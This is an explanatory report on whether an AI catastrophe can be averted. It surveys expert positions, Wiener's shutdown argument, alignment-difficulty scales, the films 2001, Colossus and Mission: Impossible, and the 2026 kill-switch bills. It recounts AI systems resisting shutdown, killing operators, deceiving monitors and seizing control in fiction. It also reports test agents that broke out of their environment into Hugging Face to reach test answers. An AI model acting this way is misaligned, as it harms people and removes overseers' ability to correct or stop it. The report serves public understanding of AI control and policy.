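# Can an AI Catastrophe Be Averted? The Range of Popular and Expert Views, and How Fiction and News Present Them

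## The positions, from easy shutdown to no way out

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, caused by artificial intelligence. Fraud, job losses and computer break-ins can be serious, but they are lesser harms. The fear that machines might take over is older than the computer. Samuel Butler wrote about it in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and it has since spread to people who build AI. Field (2025) recounts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many prominent AI scientists signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is and whether anyone could still avert it, and their estimates of how likely it is often don't show whether they think it can be averted.

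Most of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The worry begins with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared the difficulty to chess in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's, and people who supervise a system more capable than themselves are in the novice's position. If the system's aims are wrong and nobody notices, people may lose control of it, meaning they can no longer correct or stop it. None of these steps has to lead to the next. Engineers already find bad behaviour in today's models and train it away, and people could lose control of one program, such as a self-copying computer worm, without losing power over their future.

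The proposed remedies act at different moments. An off switch is any means of stopping an AI system that is already running, such as pulling a cable or denying a program the computing power it needs. A kill switch is an off switch required by law or proposed as policy. A pause, which comes earlier, is a deliberate halt in building more powerful AI, for a time or until some condition is met. Fatalism is the view that the catastrophe will come whatever people do.

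### Six positions

The scale below orders opinions by how much their holders think it would take to avert a catastrophe. The scale is this report's own, and the people on it did not choose their places.

1. People could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. The reasoning, which QOSHE's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) likens to old tech-support advice, is that an AI is only a computer system that people designed. This is a common reply more than a school with a leader. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* calls it perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, and 35% of the experts who answered the question for Field agreed with it, mostly people who see AI as a controllable tool.

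2. An off switch works if engineers build it in beforehand. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, holds this for one kind of system: where a single operator controls a centralised AI entirely, he considers emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible", according to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. He thinks it much harder once programs have permission to act on other machines.

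3. Ordinary engineering and regulation will suffice. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, comes closest to this, because he traces any harm from AI back to the way people built and deployed it. In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) he blames a recent security incident on a badly engineered test environment, and he wants regulators to force companies to disclose their training data and testing.

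4. Only a large effort and a slower pace will do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development, outside evaluators inside the companies and cooperation between rival countries. The reason, as enikos.gr's *AI* summarised the warnings of competitors who backed him, is that the technology could outrun the efforts to keep it under control.

5. Only not building superintelligence will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold this because, in The Spectator's account of their case, a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere and so leave nothing to switch off. The view has reached popular science too: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson wants a global treaty against superintelligence, as TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* reports.

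6. Nothing will do. Clear advocates of fatalism are scarce. The mathematician Alan Turing came near it in a talk of about 1951, when he reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, so that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". That is a forecast, though, more than an argument that every precaution must fail.

A person's place on this scale depends on what they think would be enough, which is different from what they support. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, told the BBC that lawmakers may need to make kill switches mandatory. He could also think, as Amodei does, that the industry must slow down. Fatalism can be partial too. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported on a British dispute in which the objection was that one country's brake would be futile if another country built superintelligence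 anyway. Someone who believes that could still think a treaty between all the countries concerned would work.

Some well-known opinions do not fit on the scale. NDTV reports that Donald Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax, which leaves open what people could do if the danger were real.

### Why a probability does not settle the matter

P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe. Field reports values from 99% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, to effectively zero for Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics among AI researchers. A small calculation shows why a high number doesn't necessarily mean despair, or a low one confidence that people have the risk under control.

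Suppose that a catastrophe can come only through superintelligence. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built).

One person puts the chance that somebody builds superintelligence at 90%, and the chance of catastrophe if that happens at 20%. Another puts the first at 20% and the second at 90%. Multiplying the two chances gives 18% in both cases, so both people would report the same p(doom) in a survey.

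They agree on almost nothing else. The first thinks that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built, but that the result will probably be tolerable. She has little reason to support a treaty and good reason to fund alignment research, since work that cut her second factor from 0.2 to 0.1 would halve her total to 9%. The second thinks that superintelligence would very probably be fatal, and that people can prevent the catastrophe by not building it. His 18% depends on that restraint. If it collapsed and his first factor rose to 0.9, his p(doom) would be 81%.

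Even the two factors don't show whether someone thinks a catastrophe can be prevented. Another person might have no faith in treaties and also put P(built) at 0.2, only because the engineering looks too hard. To find out what people think about prevention, we have to ask how much they think action would change the probability of catastrophe. A fatalist thinks catastrophe is close to certain and that action would not change the probability.

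Some of the gloomiest people in the debate are not fatalists by that test. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* relies on Yampolskiy's work for the claim that the problem of controlling such an AI has no solution. But *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* quotes him as saying that AI scientists who understood the danger would be "better off not building" it. His 99% estimate fits the fifth position, since advice not to build makes sense only if people could take it. Yudkowsky (2022) similarly listed reasons in *AGI Ruin* to expect alignment to fail, but added that none of them made it impossible for human science given a hundred years to work on it. He thinks people lack that time and the chance to get it wrong first.

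### Turing and Wiener on stopping the machine

Turing raised the idea of an off switch as early as 15 May 1951, in a BBC radio talk. He asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if people could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all. His remark about the switch was about human pride, and he did not claim that the switch would fail. Historians still disagree over how much of his talk about machines taking control was ironic.

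Nine years later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), gave a reason why a working switch might not help. It disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that learned from the record of its games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, could beat the person who had programmed it.

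Wiener then argued that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism comes when it no longer matters. With a machine that works faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". To avert a disaster, he argued, operators need both a way to change the machine's course and the information that it is time to act. He compared an operator without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal about his body's position.

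Wiener's most everyday example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, though he could have stopped it on any day of those six months. The example doesn't require superintelligence or a machine that resists. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) raises the further difficulty that an AI might evade its operators, and therefore calls it unknown whether people could stop such a system.

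Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is essentially what is now called the alignment problem, and it means the answer to "could we stop it?" depends on how hard that problem is.

### Two scales of difficulty from 2023

Two attempts to chart this difficulty came from Anthropic in 2023. The company published the first on 8 March, in the same statement as the chess comparison, and described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, safety techniques that already existed are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI does much of the judging by a set of written principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe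 is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", so people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI.

These scenarios match the third, fourth and fifth positions above fairly well, but none matches the sixth. Even for the worst case, Anthropic proposed gathering evidence that safety techniques cannot work and warning the world's institutions so that they can prevent dangerous systems from being built. For a case just short of the worst, it considered pausing AI progress while research continued.

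The company gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. When a reader asked *how likely does Anthropic think each is?*, it explained that it worked mostly on the middle of the range because effort there seemed likely to help most. Such effort might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%. The company also admitted in its statement that the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about which scenario is true.

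Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, drew the second scale in an informal Twitter thread. It is a single line from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P vs. NP as marks of increasing difficulty. P vs. NP is the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an online essay of July 2023, made the idea more exact by specifying which techniques would be enough at each level. Human feedback suffices at the second level and Constitutional AI at the third. The next three need AI-assisted supervision and, by the sixth, tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. At the seventh, systems routinely defeat oversight, but people can still contain them and experiment on them. People lose that ability from the eighth level on, and an off switch would stop being useful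 at roughly that point. At the tenth, alignment is impossible. The essay placed the practice of 2023 between the second and third levels.

Researchers still argue in these terms. Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, judged current models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but still thought it quite possible that alignment is a problem the size of the Apollo program. He argued that people can check today's models by reading what they do, so researchers have not yet faced the hard part, which is supervising systems too clever to check. He doubted that the problem is as hard as P vs. NP, but allowed that it could come close.

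Others have pointed out that a scale of difficulty measures only part of preventability. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that even an easy problem could kill everyone if governments and developers do not take the risk of extinction more seriously. The time available also matters. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 essay, estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that Apollo took a couple of orders of magnitude more. These estimates are rough, and one came from a chatbot. The essay concludes that alignment research will "very likely not" be finished in time, and suggests ways to change that.

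## The off switch in three films: 2001, Colossus and Mission: Impossible

Fredric Brown, an American mystery and science fiction writer, told the story of a failed off switch in about a page. In "Answer", from his 1954 collection *Angels and Spaceships*, engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine, and Dwar Ev throws the switch that connects them. Dwar Reyn asks whether there is a God, a question no earlier machine could answer. The machine replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky "struck him down and fused the switch shut", in the text that Calum Chace, a writer on AI, has put online.

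Dwar Ev can hardly do better once the machine has answered. He sees the danger within a second and immediately goes for the switch beside him. Unlike the operators Norbert Wiener worried about, he knows when to turn the machine off, but it is already too late. The story fits position 5 on the scale, that only not building the machine will prevent catastrophe, better than position 6, fatalism, because the engineers could have left the planets unconnected, though nobody in the story suggests it. A writer for Bustle credits Brown with getting to the heart of every fear people have about technology. Perhaps he did, but he did it by making the machine all-powerful from its first second, without explaining how a computer controls lightning.

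A two-hour film needs an obstacle that its characters can fight. That obstacle is different in *2001*, in *Colossus* and in the last two *Mission: Impossible* films.

### A switch that works too late

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake while three colleagues hibernate. HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna system will fail. The astronauts fetch the part and find nothing wrong with it. Mission control, which has its own HAL 9000, concludes that the ship's computer has made a mistake, but HAL blames human error.

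Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod where they think HAL can't hear them, but HAL reads their lips through the window. They agree to put the part back and see whether it fails. If it doesn't, they will disconnect HAL's higher functions and keep the automatic systems the ship needs. Bowman says that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever disconnected a 9000 computer, and he isn't sure what HAL would think about it.

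HAL kills Poole outside the ship, cuts off life support to the three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back in after he goes out to recover Poole's body. Bowman forces his way through an emergency airlock without a helmet. He climbs into the room that holds HAL's memory and removes the memory blocks one by one while HAL pleads with him, loses its faculties and finally sings a song from its earliest training. The other four crew members are dead, and Bowman travels on to Jupiter alone.

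HAL is easy to switch off once Bowman reaches the memory room, where he needs only a small hand tool and HAL can defend itself only by talking. He almost fails to get there because HAL also controls the pods, the doors and the life support. Hussein Abbass thinks this kind of access to other machines makes shutdown much harder. The astronauts also lose time because they sensibly decide to test the antenna part before they risk disabling a healthy computer on which their lives depend. HAL kills members of the crew during the delay.

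Position 2, that an off switch works if engineers build it in beforehand, fits the film fairly well. HAL's makers left a place where a person could take the machine apart, and Bowman uses it to shut HAL down. But HAL threatens only one ship, which falls short of an AI catastrophe. If there were many such computers, there might not be someone like Bowman to stop each one.

Kubrick was reluctant to explain why HAL turns on the crew. When Charlie Kohler asked him a few days after the premiere, for the magazine *EYE*, he replied that he didn't like to interpret the story. He later told the critic Joseph Gelmis, in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. Another explanation draws on early drafts of the script and on the sequel, *2010*, which suggest that officials on Earth had ordered HAL to hide the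 mission's real purpose from the astronauts. According to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, some viewers think this order conflicted with HAL's basic programming and gradually broke it.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the secret order caused the breakdown, the officials could have saved the crew by letting HAL tell the truth. Position 3 relies on ordinary corrections of human mistakes like this one. If any machine clever enough to learn will come to feel pride and fear, better orders would have helped less.

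Kubrick leaned towards the second explanation. He told Gelmis that most advanced computer theorists thought a machine that was more intelligent than people and learned from experience would inevitably have emotions. In Kloman's *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, a *New York Times* interview of April 1968, he had said only that emotions "may be" part of such a machine's equipment. Machine emotions are a weaker basis for worry than Wiener's argument, because his examples of the checkers program and the bottle factory don't depend on the machine having emotions.

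Kubrick sought expert advice. He told Kohler that computer experts broadly agreed on the idea of an ultra-intelligent machine. IBM advised him on HAL's details, and Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert* describes a memo of August 1966 in which Kubrick worried about how much the company knew of HAL's flaws. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, recalled for Web of Stories that Kubrick came to ask him about the state of computer graphics. The agreement Kubrick reported was about whether such machines would exist, not whether a crew could switch one off. He and Clarke answered that second question as storytellers.

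Kloman wrote that *2001* opened to lukewarm reviews and left many viewers puzzled about its meaning. Some critics complained that they cared more about HAL than about the astronauts. Kubrick replied to Gelmis that HAL was the central character of that part of the film, and that a human actor in the role would obviously have had the best part. Abrams also writes in *What Was HAL?* that Kubrick seems to have spent more time and care on HAL than on the film's humans.

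*2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)*, a commentary on a University of Southern California website, calls Bowman's almost wordless disconnection of HAL heartbreaking and points out that it mirrors the earlier scene in which HAL silently watches the sleepers die. Kubrick wondered at what point an intelligent machine would deserve the same consideration as a living creature. If HAL deserves it, Bowman has killed someone in self-defence, and an operator who felt that way might be reluctant to turn a machine off even when able to. None of the six positions covers this case.

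Kubrick talked about preventing catastrophe in 1968, though he had nuclear weapons in mind. He told Kloman that as long as people had the means to destroy all life, careful planning and reasonable cooperation would not be enough to avoid an eventual catastrophe. He called technical measures "first aid" and said the real problem was moral, spiritual or perhaps evolutionary. That view is bleaker than the HAL episode, in which a technical measure succeeds. He thought the way out was for humanity to transform into some higher form of life, an answer that is also missing from the scale.

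### A computer that its makers sealed

In Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), nobody can reach the computer to switch it off. Charles Forbin has built it to control the United States' nuclear weapons and has sealed it inside a mountain, with its own power supply and a lethal belt of radiation around it. A deterrent works only if the enemy believes that nobody can disable it, so the designers made the computer inaccessible to saboteurs and wavering politicians, which also left the designers unable to reach it themselves.

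Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. The two computers start with elementary mathematics and within hours reach mathematics their makers can't follow. Alarmed, the American president and the Soviet leader cut the connection. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country. The leaders give way in time for Colossus to intercept the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex. This is close to the situation Wiener described. By the time the leaders decide to interfere, the computers control the missiles and can punish them for it.

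Colossus puts Forbin under constant observation. He persuades it that he needs private nights with a lover, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so that she can carry messages to the others. Two programmers try to overload the computer, which notices and has them shot. Technicians also use the routine servicing of the missiles to replace working parts with dummies. The plan seems to succeed until Colossus detonates two warheads in their silos and reveals that it had seen the sabotage all along. Bowman and Poole fail because HAL can watch them plotting. Forbin can plot in private, but the sabotage has to happen where Colossus can see it.

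At the end, Colossus broadcasts to the world. It promises to end war, and in time famine and disease, for everyone who obeys, and threatens to kill those who don't. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it, and the film ends with his reply that they never will.

Colossus is the only one of the three stories that ends in an AI catastrophe as the first section defined it. Most people survive, and they may even live longer, but they have lost their power over the future for as long as the machine lasts. The machine also prevents war, as its makers wanted, by taking the weapons away from both sides. Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine would have helped Forbin more than any of his later plots.

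The film's place on the scale depends on the day. On the morning before the launch, position 2 is still open, because Forbin can still leave himself a way in. A week later he is close to position 6, and every attempt to regain control gets more people killed. The scale records what a person thinks would be enough, and Forbin's answer would have changed completely within days because he had lost options, without any change in his opinions about computers. The same could happen to a real engineer who holds position 2 and puts off building the switch.

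Sargent and his screenwriter, James Bridges, kept the ending of D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which the computer wins. Jones reversed that outcome in two sequels, published in 1974 and 1977. Visitors from Mars help to disable Colossus, but it turns out that they wanted it out of the way so that they could take half of the Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. So people in Jones's series never regain control by themselves, and stopping the machine exposes them to a worse danger that it might have protected them from. The film came out in 1970, before either sequel, and drew a small audience. It cost $2 million to make, and its recorded takings were about $309,000.

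### An AI that governments want to own

Far more people saw Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), which took about $571 million and $599 million at the box office. Tom Cruise plays Ethan Hunt, an agent of a secret American organisation called the Impossible Mission Force. His enemy is the Entity, an AI that has escaped its makers and can falsify any digital information. In the opening scene of the first film, it deceives the crew of a Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*, who die when their own torpedo turns back on them. The wreck contains the Entity's original source code, and a two-part key gives access to it.

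This makes the Entity technically easier to stop than Colossus, since somebody with the key and the code could destroy it, but almost nobody with power wants to. Each government hopes to command the Entity, because whoever controls it could decide what everyone else believes. Hunt wants to destroy it, so he has to run from his own side as well as from Gabriel, the assassin who works for the AI. The British critics of a national brake on AI had a similar rivalry in mind, but the governments in the film compete for a machine that has already killed people.

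*Dead Reckoning* ends with Hunt holding the key and the Entity still at large, a problem left for the sequel two years later. McQuarrie could have ended on a cliffhanger, and GamesRadar+'s *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning’s surprise ending choice kept Tom Cruise up at night* gives his reasons for sending audiences home satisfied instead. The satisfaction comes from Hunt beating Gabriel in the fight for the key.

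By the second film the Entity is taking over one country's nuclear arsenal after another, with help from a doomsday cult whose members have infiltrated governments and armed forces. The American president, Erika Sloane, has about three days before it controls every missile. Her advisers propose a pre-emptive nuclear strike. She gives Hunt that time instead, over the objections of Eugene Kittridge, the director of the CIA, who wants the Entity for the United States.

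Hunt's colleague Luther Stickell has written a program, the "Poison Pill", that can attack the Entity when connected to the module from the submarine. Gabriel steals the program and leaves Stickell with a bomb that kills him. Hunt dives to the wreck for the module and later climbs from one biplane to another to take the program back from Gabriel. The Entity plans to survive the nuclear war in a data bunker in South Africa. By connecting the program to the module, Hunt tricks the Entity into fleeing onto a small drive, where his partner Grace traps it moments before the launch.

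Yudkowsky and Soares object to off switches because a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, and that objection ought to apply to the Entity. McQuarrie and his co-writer, Erik Jendresen, get around it by giving the Entity a reason to be in one place. It wants a nuclear war that would destroy the networks it lives on, so it needs a refuge. An AI whose plan didn't threaten its own networks would not have had to enter the trap.

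Several characters expect the Entity's destruction to bring down the world's networks. This could have been the hardest choice in any of these films, since Hunt would save humanity from the AI by sacrificing the systems that feed and connect people. But the collapse does not come, as Fangirlish (2025) noted, and no one on screen has to justify having risked it. The losses are individual deaths, above all Stickell's.

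The Entity's purpose was also hard to convey. McQuarrie told TheWrap that characters in early versions discussed the Entity before viewers knew what it was, so he added an opening with a voice-over that explains what it is, what it wants and how it operates. The Federalist's reviewer (2025) still complained that the film never makes clear why the Entity wants to annihilate mankind. Without knowing its motive, viewers can't judge whether better engineering would have prevented the danger, the question that divides position 3 from the more pessimistic positions. Kubrick also left HAL's motive open, but he gave viewers enough information to debate it.

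Other critics were more interested in Cruise than in the AI. The film scholar Tom Gunning, reviewing *The Final Reckoning* for Film Comment, admired the visible muscular strain in the biplane sequence and called the object of the fight "the doodad that will destroy the Entity". The phrase is fair, because the drama depends on whether one man can hold on to a wing, and how the machine is stopped hardly matters to it.

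At the end, Grace hands Hunt the drive in Trafalgar Square and he walks away into the crowd. Journalists disagreed about whether the Entity survived. Fangirlish wrote that it was destroyed, while Gizmodo's *Ethan Hunt Doesn’t Die in the New ‘Mission Impossible’* said that it survived, as Hunt did. The difference matters for preventability because a captured AI is safe only as long as its keeper is safe. McQuarrie was pleased with the scene and told USA Today, in remarks that *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained by Director* repeats, that he had always wanted to end a *Mission* that way. The Federalist's reviewer found the ending only open-ended and disappointing.

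The Mission: Impossible films are closest to position 4, that only a large effort and a slower pace can avert catastrophe, because stopping the Entity takes enormous effort from Hunt's team and help from an American aircraft carrier. But they fit it awkwardly. People who hold position 4 want institutions to act early, through research, outside inspection and agreements between rivals. In these films, institutions are the main obstacle, nobody proposes slowing anything down, and humanity survives because the one person who could own the Entity happens not to want it.

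### What President Biden watched at Camp David

President Joe Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* one weekend at Camp David before signing an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order required leading developers, among other things, to share the results of their safety tests with the government. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article published the same day, describes how Biden became interested in AI, based on an account by Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed said that even if Biden had come to the film without any fears about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

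The story grew as others retold it. Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, went further, although the article quoted Reed's sentence, which implies that Biden might already have been worried. Popverse was more careful, allowing the film a slight influence at most and noting that Reed had not said when the screening took place and that the order had been months in the making.

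The known dates don't favour the stronger versions. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, but Biden had already met civil society groups in San Francisco in June to discuss AI, and had told them to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien also mention two meetings of his science advisers and two of his Cabinet on the subject. According to Reed, the examples that alarmed Biden were of lesser harms: fake pictures of himself and his dog, and software that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. These led him to give priority to labelling AI-made content. He also worried about another lesser harm, criminals using cloned voices to cheat older people.

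A smaller effect of the film on the order is harder to rule out. In the film, the Entity imitates the voice of one of Hunt's friends to send him the wrong way, so a viewer who had just heard a demonstration of voice cloning would have seen a machine with its own plans use the same trick. The passage of the order closest to the film is its definition of the most powerful models, which includes those that could evade human control through deception. But researchers had been discussing that danger for years, and the officials who drafted the order did not need the film to learn about it.

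Reed's account is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that a close aide thought it had added to his worries. Reed did not claim that the film changed the order. Showing that would require drafts from before and after the screening, or a participant who remembered a provision that came out of it, and Reed offered neither. We also can't tell from his account whether Biden thought people could stop such a machine. The Entity is still at large at the end of *Dead Reckoning*, and the American officials in the film are trying to get control of it for themselves.

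## The kill switch proposals of 2026

A test that went wrong helped prompt calls in Congress for an AI off switch. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could attack computer systems. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, reported that the models found weaknesses in both OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems, exploited them in sequence, and reached a database that held solutions to the test.

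OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes a company statement that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found little puzzling about the result, and in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) he described "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". That description is accurate but incomplete, because OpenAI had meant the agents to hack only inside the test. The break-in worried lawmakers because the agents had crossed a boundary that their makers expected to hold.

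### What the House bill would require

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House. The draft is stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so the bill is unlikely to have been a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, a concern Reason had relayed. The break-in drew attention to a bill the sponsors were already writing. Lieu also cited Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a reason for it.

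The bill applies only to the largest commercial systems. It covers a system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would also have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that rely on it to an earlier version.

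The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order, on the company's own machines. The company would have to obey even while it appealed. It could ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company just above the revenue threshold would lose a year's income from the system in 25 days, though a much larger company could keep paying for longer.

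Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. That could be unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, or concealment of an ability or action from the people monitoring the system. It could also be a "loss-of-control scenario", which the sponsors define as the pursuit of any goal that the developer or operator did not intend. This definition is much broader than the usual sense of losing control, and it lets officials step in before anyone gets hurt. But they would still need to find out in time. If a system concealed its actions well, they would be in the position of Wiener's operator, who has a working switch but doesn't know that he should use it.

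It is doubtful whether the bill would have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" (tests that look for a system's flaws), and that OpenAI had not released the model involved. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The second objection is harder to answer, because an unreleased model has earned nothing in the previous year. On a strict reading, the bill would not cover even a very successful new model in its first year on sale. Homeland Security could fix this, because it would have to update both definitions every year.

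On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He has more influence than he had in July, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, after the party won both houses in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate for the next Congress.

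That may not be enough. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans also want a kill switch. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed an AI Emergency Button Act of his own, but the Senate blocked it in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress still had no consensus on which of the many AI proposals could become law.

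### California changes its mind

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. On 18 September 2026, days after a round of warnings from inside the AI laboratories, he signed an executive order that reopened the question of a kill switch. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes in the law, but it did not require anyone to install a switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

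Their report recommends a power that officials could use earlier than the one in the House bill. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control, without waiting for an incident. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours. The House bill allows 15 days for a report.

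Newsom's office has since drafted legislation. On 23 November, Newsom asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The legislature returns on 7 December, and California has no such power until it acts.

The state would step in when a developer cannot or will not contain the danger itself. An unwilling company might obey an order backed by a large fine, but a company that has tried and failed to stop its system cannot obey. Officials would then have to turn to others, such as the owners of the data centres where the system runs.

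### Refusals in London and Washington

In September, the British government turned down calls for a kill switch. Hale reported the refusal and the objection that a purely national switch would be futile. The objection is a good reason not to expect a British law to stop an American superintelligence. It is a weaker argument against a power to stop harmful systems running in British data centres, because those systems could do a lot of damage without being superintelligent.

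Asked about a kill switch for AI on Fox Business in April 2026, Trump said there "should be" one, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026), but he gave no details of who would control it. By September he was dismissing the warnings about AI as exaggerated. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", in a post quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The same month he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading technology companies, whom he has encouraged to police themselves.

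He cited competition with China, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, similarly argued that a rush to regulate would lose the race. Vice President JD Vance instead distrusted the companies, and in AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026) he compared their pleas for regulation to a Trojan horse.

None of these reasons concerns whether a switch would work, and the argument about competition applies poorly to a kill switch, because a company can keep building more powerful models while maintaining the ability to turn them off. While a pause would slow the race by design, a requirement to maintain a switch would slow it mainly through paperwork, or if officials used the switch often.

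### What a shutdown would involve

Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, told AFP that the image of one button for switching off AI is misleading, because no single person controls all the companies, software and services. NDTV reported his remarks in the same article as Abbass's views. A shutdown always applies to a particular system, and how hard it is depends on where that system runs and what else relies on it.

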